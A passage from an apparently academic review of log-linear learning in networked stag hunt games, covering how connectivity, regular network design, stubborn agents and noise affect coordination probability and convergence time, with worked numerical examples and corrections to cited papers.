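With 14 agents on a ring, θ = 0.3 and β = 2, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states, whose weights can be summed using a two-by-two matrix. Its entry for neighbouring actions a and b is exp(β(ab − θ(a + b))), which is 1 for two hare hunters, 0.549 for a mismatch and 2.226 for two stag hunters. The matrix has eigenvalues 2.435 and 0.790, so the weights sum to 2.435¹⁴ + 0.790¹⁴. The state in which everyone hunts stag has weight 2.226¹⁴, so its probability is about (2.226/2.435)¹⁴, or 0.28.

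The 4-regular network here is a ring in which each agent also links to the agents two places away, and in the complete network every agent links to every other agent.

| Network of 14 agents | K | Probability of all stag at β = 2 | Lower bound | β needed for 95% | β at which the bound guarantees 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| Ring with second neighbours | 4 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
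| Complete network | 13 | above 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 2.2 |

The jump from the ring to the 4-regular network occurs because a lone hare hunter loses more when it has more neighbours. If they all hunt stag, it loses K(1 − θ), which is 1.4 on the ring and 2.8 on the 4-regular network. The state in which one particular agent hunts hare and the rest hunt stag is therefore exp(−2.8), or 6 per cent, as probable as all stag on the ring, and exp(−5.6), or 0.4 per cent, as probable on the 4-regular network.

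The bound is correct but loose because the proof drops the half point that the potential subtracts for each mismatched link. The bound therefore equals the probability that 14 agents all pick stag when each decides separately, as if exactly half its neighbours were hunting stag. In the actual process, agents mostly see neighbours who already agree with each other, which makes further agreement more likely.

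Solving the bound for β gives an upper limit on the rationality a group needs, and this limit is proportional to 1/K. A corollary in the paper states that the required β itself is proportional to 1/K, which doesn't follow from an upper limit alone. It is nearly true in the example, where the product of K and the β needed for 95 per cent is 8.3 on the ring, 8.1 with four neighbours and 8.0 on the complete network. For a target of 50 per cent the products differ more, at 4.8 on the ring and 4.5 on the complete network. When lone deviants are the only failures common enough to matter, a group that tolerates a failure probability δ needs a β of roughly ln(N/δ) / (K(1 − θ)), which explains the near-proportionality at demanding targets.

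### More links or higher stakes?

Part of the apparent effect of connectivity comes from higher stakes. Payoffs add up over neighbours, so an agent with 13 neighbours has 6.5 times as much at stake as an agent with two, and under the logit rule higher stakes mean fewer errors.

We can separate the two by giving each agent its average payoff per neighbour and setting β to 4, so that the ring behaves exactly as before. The ring's probability of all stag stays at 0.28, but the complete network's falls from above 0.999, when payoffs were summed, to 0.38. Extra links still help, but only a little. How much better a denser team coordinates therefore depends on whether its members care more in total when they have more partners or spread the same amount of care among them.

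*Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023) uses an earlier version of the model, in which extra links can make it harder to coordinate on stag. An agent's payoff from stag is the share of its neighbours hunting stag minus D × K/N, where D is the difficulty of the whole task, K is the agent's number of neighbours and N is the number of agents. Extra links no longer raise the stakes, but they raise the share of neighbours who must hunt stag before an agent gains by joining them. With 14 agents and D = 2.1, that share is 0.3 on a ring and 0.6 with four neighbours, so the extra links make all hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. Zhang and Vasconcelos therefore claim only that more connected agents can be less rational and still coordinate "in some scenarios".

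### Coordinated on what?

The theorems are about the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether that is all stag or all hare. Swapping the names of the two actions and replacing θ with 1 − θ changes the potential only by a constant, so at θ = 0.7 the figures in the table are the probabilities of all hare: 0.28 on the ring, 0.95 with four neighbours and above 0.999 on the complete network. All stag, the better outcome, has a probability of about one in 260,000 on the ring and about one in 5.6 billion with four neighbours.

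At β = 2, agents on the ring earn an average of −0.07 per round because some keep hunting stag without partners. The extra links in the complete network raise the average to practically 0, a tiny gain compared with the 0.6 that each agent on the ring would earn if everyone hunted stag. Raising β has a similar effect. Agents on the ring average −0.2 when they choose at random, and their average rises to 0 but no higher as β grows.

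Noisy choice therefore causes the mixed play but not the inefficient coordination. At θ = 0.7, less noise makes the inefficient outcome more certain. A designer who wants agents to choose stag has to change the payoffs or how the agents reason, because adding links or reducing errors won't lead them to choose it.

At θ = ½, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, and over the long run the agents spend as much time all hunting stag as all hunting hare. At β = 2, the 14 agents choose the same action only 2.5 per cent of the time on the ring, but almost always on the complete network.

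### Everyone, or nearly everyone

All of these probabilities count a state as a success only if every agent conforms. On the ring at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, that happens 28 per cent of the time, and exactly one agent hunts hare another 24 per cent of the time. But on average 87 per cent of the agents hunt stag, and each agent earns 1.07 per round, about three-quarters of the possible 1.4.

The gap between the two measures widens as the group grows, because at fixed β and K the probability that everyone agrees falls exponentially with N. A K-regular network always contains a set of at least N/(K + 1) agents, no two of whom are neighbours. Given everyone else's actions, these agents choose independently, and each picks stag with probability at most p = 1/(1 + exp(−βK(1 − θ))), the probability when all its neighbours hunt stag. The probability that everyone picks stag is therefore at most p^(N/(K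 + 1)). The same argument limits the probability that everyone picks hare.

On a ring of 100 agents with θ = 0.3 and β = 2, the probability that all hunt stag is about one in 8,000, but on average 87 per cent of them do. With 1,000 agents in the 4-regular arrangement, all of them hunt stag only about 2 per cent of the time, although on average only about four hunt hare. The same behaviour can therefore count as failure if coordination means unanimity, and as near-perfect coordination if it is measured by what a typical agent does.

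Miękisz (2002), in *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players*, defines a different notion of stability. The usual notion holds the number of players fixed and lets the noise vanish. His holds the noise fixed at a low level and lets the number of players grow, and a convention is stable if most players follow it most of the time. These can give different results. He constructs games with three actions on a square grid in which one action is both the safest and the best for everyone, and survives as the noise vanishes, yet hardly anyone plays it when the noise is low but fixed and the population is large. In such systems, how often a convention is played depends on the number of similar states as well as the potential of each, so a slightly worse convention can prevail if it has many more near-variants with only slightly lower potential.

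That reversal can't happen in a stag hunt on a regular network. Each state has a mirror image in which every agent does the opposite, and both have the same mismatched links. When θ is below ½, the state with more stag hunters has the higher potential, so it is more probable. A stag majority of any size is therefore more likely than a hare majority of the same size, at any β above 0 and any N.

### Quantal response equilibrium

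Log-linear learning describes a process. A related idea puts the same noise into the definition of equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined, players choose noisily, each knows how noisily the others choose, and their beliefs about one another are correct. If every agent on a K-regular network hunts stag with the same probability p, the logit version requires

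p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βK(p − θ))).

The p on the right is what agents believe about their neighbours, and the p on the left is how they then behave. As β goes to infinity, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

An agent in log-linear learning responds to its neighbours' current actions, while an agent in a quantal response equilibrium responds to the probabilities of those actions. On the 14-agent ring at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, the equilibrium equation has one solution, in which each agent hunts stag with probability p = 0.92, close to the 87 per cent under log-linear learning. The patterns of error differ more, because agents in the equilibrium err independently, and the neighbour of a hare hunter hunts hare 8 per cent of the time, like anyone else. Under log-linear learning the figure is 41 per cent, because one agent's error makes its neighbour's more likely and hare hunters cluster. *Discrete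 Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017), which studies agents who choose their links as well as their actions, makes the same point in general terms. It finds that no set of independent random choices can produce the stationary distribution, which is closer to a correlated equilibrium, where players' choices depend on one another.

The equation can also have several solutions, whereas the learning process always has exactly one stationary distribution. On the complete network of 14 agents, with θ and β as before, the equation has three solutions, at p very close to 1, p = 0.26 and p = 0.0004. Following the solution from p = ½ at β = 0 as β rises leads to the one near 1, so this selection method agrees with risk dominance. But the solution at 0.0004, where nearly everyone hunts hare, is also a quantal response equilibrium. In the same game, log-linear learning gives a probability above 0.999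 to everyone hunting stag.

Both answers are useful, for different spans of time. When each agent responds to very many others, chance averages out and the group moves almost predictably. *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality* (2026) shows that, in very large populations of humans and machines with different values of β, logit choice settles close to a quantal response equilibrium. In *Population Games*, Blume warns against inferring long-run behavior from this predictable motion, which can settle near either convention, while the random process spends most of its time near only one. A complete network of 14 agents that all start on hare stays near the solution at 0.0004 for a long time. An agent facing 13 hare hunters picks stag about once in every 2,400 revisions, and stag becomes the better choice for the others only when at least four agents hunt it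 at once.

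## Designing networks and teams for imperfect agents

An engineer who builds a team of robots, sensors or software agents often cannot make each member choose more reliably, but can usually decide which members to link. Wang and colleagues treat the network as a substitute for rationality, since better links may still bring the team to the risk-dominant equilibrium when β is stuck at a low value. In most of the examples below, θ is 0.3 and the risk-dominant equilibrium is all stag. At θ = 0.7 the same numbers apply, but the equilibrium is all hare, which is the worse option.

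### Adding a link

Wang and colleagues prove that a new link between any two agents raises the probability of the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever the shape of the network. Suppose that the link joins agents i and j. It adds 1 − 2θ to the potential of a state in which both hunt stag, −θ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When θ is below ½, 1 − 2θ is the largest of the three, and the all-stag state always gets it. The link therefore multiplies the weight of all stag by exp(β(1 − 2θ)) and multiplies the weight of every state in which i or j hunts hare by less, so the share of all stag rises. When θ is above ½, the largest of the three is 0, which the all-hare state always gets. (The published proof treats a state with one stag hunter on the new link as unchanged. Its potential actually falls by θ, which only strengthens the result.)

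Adding a link can improve coordination only modestly. On the ring of 14 agents at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, one extra link raises the probability that all agents play stag from 0.28 to 0.34, whether it joins agents two places apart or on opposite sides.

The position of the new link matters more when some agents have few neighbours. If the 14 agents stand in a line instead of a ring, the probability that all hunt stag is 0.19. A link between two agents well inside the line raises it to 0.23, but a link between the two ends raises it to 0.28. An agent at the end has only one neighbour and mistakenly hunts hare 20 per cent of the time when that neighbour hunts stag. A second stag-hunting neighbour cuts this to 6 per cent.

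### Sharing out a fixed number of links

Links use bandwidth, energy or attention, so suppose that the designer can place only M of them among N agents. The potential of all stag is (1 − 2θ)M wherever the links go. Its stationary probability is exp(β(1 − 2θ)M)/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of exp(βΦ) over all states, so the best network is the one with the smallest Z. Because Z has 2^N terms, computing it for every possible network is impractical except for very small teams.

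For small β, Wang and colleagues get around this with a series expansion. Write s_i = 1 if agent i hunts stag and s_i = −1 if it hunts hare. The potential then becomes Φ = (¼ − θ)M + X, where

X = ¼ × (sum of s_i s_j over all links) + c × (sum of d_i s_i over all agents), with c = ¼ − θ/2.

Now average over all 2^N states, counting each equally. Every s_i is 1 as often as −1, so X averages to zero. When X is squared, the cross terms also average to zero, which leaves

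σ² = M/16 + c² × (sum of d_i² over all agents).

Since exp(βX) is close to 1 + βX + β²X²/2 when β is small,

Z ≈ 2^N × exp(β(¼ − θ)M) × (1 + β²σ²/2).

The sum of squared degrees is the only part of this that depends on where the links go. The degrees always add up to 2M, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With 14 agents and 42 links, giving every agent six neighbours makes the sum 504, while giving half the agents five and the rest seven makes it 518. For small enough β, a regular network therefore does better than any irregular one with the same number of links. If 2M/N is not a whole number, the degrees should differ by at most one.

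Wang and colleagues call the loss from unequal degrees the price of irregularity. They define it as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of coordination on the regular network and on the irregular one, and approximate it by

½β²c²N × (variance of the degrees).

The network with degrees of five and seven has a degree variance of 1. At θ = 0.3 and β = 1, the regular network is about 7 per cent more likely than this one to have every agent playing stag.

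The line and the star test the approximation more harshly, because both have 13 links for 14 agents but their squared degrees add up to 50 for the line and 182 for the star. At β = 0.5 the approximation predicts that all stag is 1.18 times as likely on the line as on the star, and the exact ratio is 1.20. At β = 2 it predicts 14, and the exact ratio is 3.3. The approximation is good where the team hardly ever coordinates. At β = 0.5, all the agents on the line hunt stag only about one time in 1,050. At β = 2 the star does badly because each of its 13 outer agents has only the hub for a neighbour. When the hub hunts stag, each outer agent does so just 80 per cent of the time, so all 13 do so together only 6 per cent of the time.

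Simulations also favour equal degrees. Wang and colleagues generated random connected networks with 14 agents and 42 links, and none reached the coordination probability of the network in which every agent has six neighbours. In further runs with several team sizes and an average of six neighbours, the price of irregularity rose roughly in proportion to N times the variance of the degrees, as the formula predicts. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, had earlier found that a regular network of 20 agents and 100 links did better than all 100 random ones they compared it with at θ = 0.45.

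### Equal degrees and bottlenecks

The expansion covers only small β. For larger β, Wang and colleagues give a guarantee based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, λ₁, which is at least 2M/N and equals it only if all degrees are equal. A larger λ₁ allows uncoordinated states with a high potential, so the regular network has the best guarantee, which is the lower bound given in the previous section. The paper's version of that bound for irregular networks, which replaces K with λ₁, is wrong. For a star of 26 agents at θ = 0.3 and β = 10, it gives a probability of at least 0.999, but the true value is 0.977. The correct bound has an additional factor that lowers the guarantee when λ₁ is large, so the regular network still has the best guarantee.

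The network with the best guarantee need not have the best probability, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether regular networks are optimal at every β. Zhang and Vasconcelos claimed to prove that any regular network beats any irregular one with the same number of agents and links. Their proof wrongly assumes that, of two lists of numbers with the same total, the one with the smaller sum of squared deviations also has the smaller sum of exponentials. For example, the lists (−1, −1, 2) and (−1.8, 0, 1.8) both total 0, and the first has the smaller sum of squares, 6 against 6.48. But at β = 3 the first has the larger sum of exponentials e^(βx), 404 against 222.

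The claim itself also fails, because an irregular network can have a higher probability of all stag than a regular one with the same number of agents and links. Both networks in this example have ten agents, with θ = 0.49 and β = 8. In the regular network, each agent has three neighbours, and a single link joins two groups of five. When one group hunts stag and the other hare, only that link is mismatched, so the team spends some of its time divided, and the probability of all stag is 0.907. The irregular network is a modified Petersen graph. In the original graph, each agent also has three neighbours, but no group is nearly cut off from the rest. Moving one end of one link leaves one agent with two neighbours and another with four, and the probability of all stag is then 0.917.

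The original Petersen graph does very slightly better still, so the example isn't evidence against equal degrees themselves. It shows that a designer also has to avoid bottlenecks, which are rare in random networks of the size simulated.

### The argument for large networks

Wang and colleagues also state that, for any β, regular networks are optimal once the network is large enough. They first show that, if all states are equally likely and no agent has too large a share of the links, X/σ approaches a normal distribution as N grows. They then replace the average of exp(βX) with exp(β²σ²/2), its value when X is exactly normal, and look for the network with the smallest σ².

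That replacement is not justified, because convergence to a bell curve describes typical states, in which about half the agents hunt stag and X is within a few σ of zero. At a fixed β, the average of exp(βX) can depend almost entirely on rare states with very high X, especially the coordinated ones. The distance of these states from the average X, measured in standard deviations, grows like √N, and convergence in distribution does not control the probabilities of states that far out.

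The normal formula can be very wrong. Suppose every agent has four neighbours and θ = ½. Then c = 0, M = 2N, σ² = N/8, and X at all stag is N/2. At β = 8, the weight of all stag is exp(4N) and the formula gives Z = 2^N × exp(4N), so the estimated probability of all stag is 2^(−N), or one in 16,384 for 14 agents. The true value is almost exactly ½, because the team is nearly always at all stag or all hare and spends equal time at each. A state in which one agent deviates is only exp(−16) times as probable as either.

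At β = 4 the formula gives (e/2)^N, which is about 73 for 14 agents, but a probability cannot exceed 1. As β grows beyond 8 the formula falls towards zero, although Wang and colleagues themselves prove that the true probability rises with β.

The conclusion may still hold for a well-chosen regular network, but this step does not prove it. When β is small, the formula is accurate but adds little to the series expansion.

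### Choosing the strength of each link

A designer may also be able to make some links stronger than others. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, give each link a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the payoffs from it. The designer chooses the weights to minimise

1/(probability of the risk-dominant equilibrium) + ρ × (sum of the weights),

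where ρ is the price of connectivity. They call this "teaming", but the members of the team are given and all have the same β. Only the links vary.

The potential is linear in the weights, so 1/probability is a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The minimization problem is therefore convex: the objective at the average of two designs is never higher than the average of their objectives. If any two agents may be linked, swapping the agents' labels leaves the objective unchanged. Averaging the best design over all labellings therefore gives an equally good design with the same weight on every link. For sufficiently rational agents, this weight falls as β rises. The probability depends only on β times the weights, so agents with a higher β can reach the same probability with weaker links.

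If some links are impossible, equal weights need not be best. The paper's example has five agents and four possible links, with β = 1, ρ = 5 and, in the notation used here, θ = 0.6. On a star, the best weight is 0.517 for every link, at a cost of 26.513. On a line, the best weights are 0.536 for the two outer links and 0.506 for the two inner ones, at a cost of 26.475. Uneven weights save almost nothing on the line, since the paper's formula gives a cost of 26.476 for equal weights of 0.521. The paper reports 29.518 for those equal weights, which would make the saving much larger.

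The example also shows a problem with the objective. At θ = 0.6 the risk-dominant equilibrium is all hare, so the designer is adding link weight that helps the team agree to leave the task alone. Even so, the optimised line is at all hare only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if all five agents chose at random and 11 per cent if every link had full weight. In a second comparison, at θ = 0.8 and over a range of β, the star had the highest cost and the line the lowest, though the differences were small. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos conjecture that the line does better because it is closer to a regular network.

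Wang and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Optimizing Coordination among Bounded Rational Agents*, choose the network weights that make a pure Nash equilibrium most likely. They do this for the communication patterns from a 1951 experiment by Harold Leavitt and Alex Bavelas, in which people could exchange messages only along set channels, and for weighted regular networks in which some links are ruled out.

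### Team members who differ

All these results assume that every agent has the same β, but real teams may mix cheap and expensive robots, or people and machines. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the more rational agents should mostly be linked to one another or spread among the less rational ones.

An agent that chooses at random can disrupt coordination much more at the centre of a network than at its edge. Suppose five agents form a star at θ = 0.3, and four of them have β = 10 while the fifth chooses at random. If the random agent is one of the outer four, the others hunt stag more than 99 per cent of the time, because the hub has three reliable neighbours. If the random agent is the hub, each outer agent sees only the hub's random choices and hunts stag just 52 per cent of the time.

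The exact formula for the stationary probabilities no longer holds when neighbours differ in β, so the theorems about links may not hold either. In the very large mixed populations studied in *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, the optimal networks are stochastic block models, in which the density of links between agents depends only on their types.

Teams can also fail to coordinate because their members differ in how much they observe. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, study agents who observe a random sample of their opponents before choosing. The agents end up coordinated when they all have the same sample size, whether small or large, but mixed play often persists when some rely on small samples and others on large ones.

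For example, take a large population at θ = 0.3 in which 55 per cent of agents are careless. A careless agent looks at two others and hunts stag if at least one of them does. The remaining 45 per cent know the true share of stag hunters. If 18 per cent of the population hunts stag, the well-informed agents hunt hare, which is the better choice because 18 is below 30. A careless agent sees at least one stag hunter 33 per cent of the time, so careless agents hunting stag make up 33 per cent of 55 per cent, or 18 per cent, of the population. The share stays at 18 per cent because small disturbances die out. If everyone were careless, even a few stag hunters would lead the whole population to hunt stag.

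Wang and colleagues also ask whether more rational agents should revise more often. If all agents share the same β, how often each one revises doesn't affect the long-run distribution, because the same agent makes the move between two states in both directions and its revision rate cancels out. This result relies on the game having a potential. The games in *Priority Coordination Games* need not have one, and there unequal revision rates change the long-run distribution even when β is small.

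### Broken links and stubborn agents

The theorems also assume that links are reliable, so that each agent sees exactly what its neighbours are doing. Suppose that both neighbours of an agent on the ring hunt stag, at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, but the agent loses sight of one of them. If it counts the missing neighbour as a hare hunter, it wrongly hunts hare 31 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. If it leaves the link out of its sum, it does so 20 per cent of the time. If only one agent of a pair can see the other, the game also loses its exact potential. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) examines log-linear learning under such failures, and *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) examines it with corrupted payoffs and reduced feedback.

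Agents that are faulty or controlled by an attacker may not respond to their neighbours at all. In related work on coordination games, Arditti, Como, Fagnani and Vanelli study agents with an outside bias towards one action, and Paarporn, Marden and colleagues study attacks on the system.

The model in this section can include stubborn agents, who never change their action. The same potential still describes the other agents' behavior, restricted to the states in which the stubborn agents play their fixed actions. On the ring of 14 at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, the probability that everyone else hunts stag is 0.135 with one stubborn hare hunter, compared with 0.28 on a ring without stubborn agents. On the complete network, that probability is above 0.999 with one stubborn hare hunter and 0.86 with five, but only 0.002 with six.

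A designer can also program some agents to hunt stag whatever happens, which can bring the rest to the better equilibrium even when it is not risk-dominant. At θ = 0.7, all 14 agents in a complete network nearly always hunt hare. If five are programmed to hunt stag, the other nine all hunt stag 14 per cent of the time in the long run. With six, the other eight all do so 99.5 per cent of the time. Unlike adding links or raising β, this moves the team to the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff.

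But these are long-run figures. If the other eight agents start at hare, each has six stag hunters among its 13 neighbours and would lose 3.1 by switching to stag, so it switches only about once in 500 revisions. Stag becomes the better choice for the rest only when four of the eight are hunting it at the same time.

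## How long it takes: noise, density and delay

When θ = 0.3 and β = 2, fourteen agents in a complete network spend more than 99.9 per cent of their time in the all-stag state in the long run. If they all start by hunting hare, however, it takes about 2.2 million revisions on average, or 154,000 per agent, before half of them hunt stag. If each agent reconsiders once a day, that is more than four centuries. The stationary distribution gives the share of time spent in each state over an unlimited run, but not how long the starting point continues to affect play.

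### Thirty errors or two

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which anyone may meet anyone. Players move towards whichever action is currently doing better. In every period, each player also has a small chance of a "mutation", which means choosing an action at random. As mutations become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

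The reason is the number of errors each transition requires. If 100 agents are all neighbours of one another and θ = 0.3, a hare hunter gains by switching once at least 30 of its 99 neighbours hunt stag. So 30 simultaneous errors are enough to move the population from all hare to all stag, while moving it back takes about 70. When errors are very rare, 30 at once are far likelier than 70 at once, so the population is almost always all stag.

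If each agent errs one time in twenty and there is one round per second, the average wait for 30 agents to err at once would be about 37 million years.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, kept the errors and the short-sighted responses but changed who meets whom. On a ring where each agent has two neighbours, two adjacent errors are enough to move everyone to stag, because best responses spread it outwards from the pair. With 100 agents who each err one time in twenty, some adjacent pair errs together in about one round in five, and stag then spreads from a single pair to everyone in fewer than 50 further rounds.

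A larger ring does not take longer to fill with stag hunters. Among 10,000 agents, adjacent pairs err together at about two dozen places in every round, and the groups of stag hunters they start grow towards one another. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, while evolutionary forces may decide the outcome when players interact with small sets of neighbours. Weidenholzer adds that a ring where everyone hunts stag is also hard to change, because any small cluster of stag hunters that survives a wave of errors spreads again.

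### Groups that can hold out alone

On networks other than a ring, a small group of pioneers may not last long enough to spread. Young, in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (2000), calls this the unravelling problem. Young's example is a square grid where matching on the new action, stag, gives a payoff of 3 and matching on the old one gives 2, so θ = 0.4. An agent needs two of its four neighbours to hunt stag, so any rectangle of stag hunters at least two agents wide is stable under best responses.

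Under noise, a rectangular block can still dissolve. In a two-by-two block, a corner agent that leaves by mistake loses only 0.4, and its companions then want to follow. An outsider that joins by mistake loses 0.6, so the block is more likely to shrink than to grow. In a four-by-four block, three agents in turn would have to leave at a loss of 0.4 each before the block lost a whole side, while growth still takes only one mistake with a loss of 0.6.

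Young's measure of resistance is stricter than the cohesiveness that Morris used for best responses. A group is r-close-knit if, for every subgroup, including the whole group, the number of links joining the subgroup to members of the group is at least r times the subgroup's total degree. In the two-by-two block, each agent has half its neighbours inside, so the block is ½-cohesive. But it has four internal links and a total degree of 16, so it is only ¼-close-knit.

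The definition of close-knit comes from the potential. Suppose that all outsiders hunt hare and a subgroup of the stag hunters switches to hare. The potential changes by θ times the subgroup's total degree, minus the number of its links inside the group. If the group is more than θ-close-knit, this change is negative for every subgroup, so the potential is highest when the whole group hunts stag. With little noise, the group then spends nearly all its time hunting stag, even if everyone else hunts hare forever. Any outsiders who hunt stag can only help keep the group there.

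How quickly the group reaches the risk-dominant action depends on its own size and links, not on the size of the population. Young proves that if every agent belongs to such a group, and no group exceeds a fixed size, then nearly everyone plays the risk-dominant action after a time that does not depend on the population's size or starting state. The groups may overlap, and they convert in parallel.

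On the ring, k agents in a row are (½ − 1/2k)-close-knit, and a square block of side h on the grid is (½ − 1/2h)-close-knit. At θ = 0.3, three agents in a row or a block of 9 is enough. At θ = 0.4 it takes six in a row or a block of 36, and at θ = 0.49 it takes 51 in a row or a block of 2,601. Even at θ = 0.49 the waiting time is independent of population size, but it may be long.

### The lowest point on the way

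Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, give an exact measure of the waiting time for any network. To get from all hare to all stag, a group has to pass through intermediate states with a lower potential. Let D be the drop in potential along the route where it drops least, taken from the worst starting state. For large β, the waiting time under the logit rule grows like exp(βD).

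On the ring at θ = 0.3, the potential is −0.6 with one stag hunter, −0.2 with two adjacent ones and +0.2 with three, so the dip from all hare, D, is 0.6.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Dip from all hare at θ = 0.3 | As the population grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.6 | stays the same |
| Ring with second neighbours | 4 | 1.4 | stays the same |
| Square grid | 4 | 1.6 | stays the same |
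| Random network | 4 | depends on size | grows in proportion to N |
| Complete network, 14 agents | 13 | 9.6 | grows with N² |
| Complete network, 100 agents | 99 | 456 | grows with N² |

Best responses alone cannot spread stag across the grid at θ = 0.3, which is above the grid's contagion threshold of ¼. Noise makes the spread possible. When an agent beside a block of stag hunters switches to stag by mistake, it loses 0.2, but the agent next to it now has two stag-hunting neighbours and gains by switching too. The rest of the row then follows. Physicists call this process nucleation, after the way a droplet grows once it has passed a critical size. The critical size does not depend on the size of the grid.

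The random network also gives each agent four neighbours, yet its waiting time grows exponentially with the population. In a random network, an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of one another. A connected group of m stag hunters, as long as it is a small part of the population, therefore has only about m − 1 links inside it and a total degree of 4m. Its potential is roughly

(m − 1) − 0.3 × 4m = −1 − 0.2m.

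Each recruit makes things worse by 0.2 until the group is a sizeable fraction of the network and its links begin to meet. On the grid, new recruits soon close squares, and each closed square adds a link inside the group.

The same sum shows when a random network is fast. With K neighbours per agent, each recruit changes the potential by about 1 − θK. When θ is below 1/K, this change is positive and a single stag-hunting neighbour is enough to convert an agent. Montanari and Saberi prove that when θ is above 1/K, the dip in the potential grows in proportion to the population.

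Well-connected networks can thus be the slowest, the opposite of what happens with a disease. One contact can pass on an infection, so a link to a distant place can start a new outbreak there. A lone stag hunter at the end of such a link is surrounded by hare hunters and gives up. Montanari and Saberi discuss this contrast with epidemic models in *The Spread of Innovations in Social Networks* (2010). They also examine small-world networks, which add some long-range links to a grid. If long links are common enough, the waiting time is exponential in the population. If most of the added links are short, stag spreads much as it does on the grid, but small, tightly connected pockets delay the last stage of its spread.

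Ellison's ring converges quickly because each agent's neighbours are close together. The small number of neighbours does not explain the speed, since agents in the slower random network also have few.

Clustering helps only some behaviours spread. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, vary both the chance that people adopt a behaviour and how much each further adopter they know raises that chance. They describe a trade-off between the reach of random networks and the reinforcement of clustered ones. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* studies best responses without noise and finds that the average path length between agents is a good indicator of how play develops. It also finds that coordination games typically take longer to settle than games in which agents want to differ from their neighbours.

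### How noise removes the trap

The waiting times so far assume that errors are rare. If errors are common, a population may leave all hare without waiting for an unlikely coincidence.

Suppose that the population is large and that each agent's neighbours are a fair sample of it. If a share x hunts stag, an agent who revises picks stag with probability

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−βK(x − θ))).

When agents revise once per unit of time on average, x changes at the rate f(x) − x. It stops changing when f(x) = x, the quantal response equilibrium condition from the section on noisy choice. Only the product βK matters, so sharper choices and more neighbours have the same effect.

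When θ = 0.3 and βK = 8, an agent surrounded by hare hunters still picks stag 8 per cent of the time. Once 8 per cent hunt stag, an agent picks it 15 per cent of the time. If everyone started by hunting hare and revised at the same time, the share hunting stag would go from 0 to 8, 15, 23, 37, 63 and then 93 per cent. It would settle at 99.6 per cent, the only rest point.

With βK = 20, agents make fewer mistakes, and the population gets stuck with almost everyone hunting hare. An agent surrounded by hare hunters picks stag only 0.25 per cent of the time, and so few stag hunters hardly affect anyone else's choice, so their share stops at 0.26 per cent. The population can reach a better rest point, where practically everyone hunts stag, only if chance first carries the share past a tipping point at 24 per cent.

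| βK | Chance of picking stag when all neighbours hunt hare | Where the share of stag hunters settles, starting from 0 | Revisions per agent until half hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8% | 99.6% | 4 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 12 | 2.7% | 4.5% | stuck |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.26% | stuck |

The trap appears where the curve f(x) first touches the line x, so the curve's slope there, βKx(1 − x), must equal 1. For θ = 0.3, these two conditions give x ≈ 0.10 and βK ≈ 11. At this βK, an agent surrounded by hare hunters errs about 3.6 per cent of the time. If agents err any less, the population stays near all hare. More noise also has a drawback, since the table shows that the population escapes fastest at βK = 4 but 8 per cent of agents end up hunting hare.

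### Where the averaging works

The equation assumes that every agent sees the population average, which is reasonable on dense networks and, more roughly, on random ones. The trap is real when agents have many neighbours. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) prove that on regular networks, if f(q) is below q for some share q, the expected time until a share q has adopted grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

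The conclusion can fail when agents have few neighbours. Arieli and colleagues give the example of a population divided into separate cliques of a fixed size. Each clique moves from hare to stag through its own members' errors, and the time this takes does not depend on the other cliques. After a while most cliques have therefore switched, however many there are.

On the ring, with two neighbours and β = 10, βK is 20, and the equation also puts the population in the trap, with 0.26 per cent hunting stag. But an agent next to a stag hunter sees half its neighbours hunting stag, and picks stag 98 per cent of the time. Groups of stag hunters form at random places and grow by about one agent at each end per revision, so half the population should be hunting stag after roughly two dozen revisions per agent.

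### Limits that hold on every network

Often nobody knows the network, or it keeps changing. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) therefore asked when agents move quickly to the better convention whatever the links are. In their model, a match on the old technology gives a payoff of 1 and a match on the new one gives 1 + g, with g > 0. An agent prefers the new technology once a share θ = 1/(2 + g) of its neighbours use it. Errors follow the logit rule, and an agent's payoff is in effect its average per neighbour, so the error rate does not fall as the number of neighbours rises.

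The difficulty is that agents see different shares of stag hunters. When a fifth of the population hunts stag, some agents may have no stag-hunting neighbours and others only stag-hunting neighbours. On a regular network, though, the shares they see average to the true share. So Kreindler and Young looked for the distribution of observed shares, with that average, that is worst for stag hunting. This amounts to replacing the graph of f with a string stretched underneath it. If the string is above the diagonal from 0 to ½, the share of stag hunters rises on average whenever they are a minority, on every regular network.

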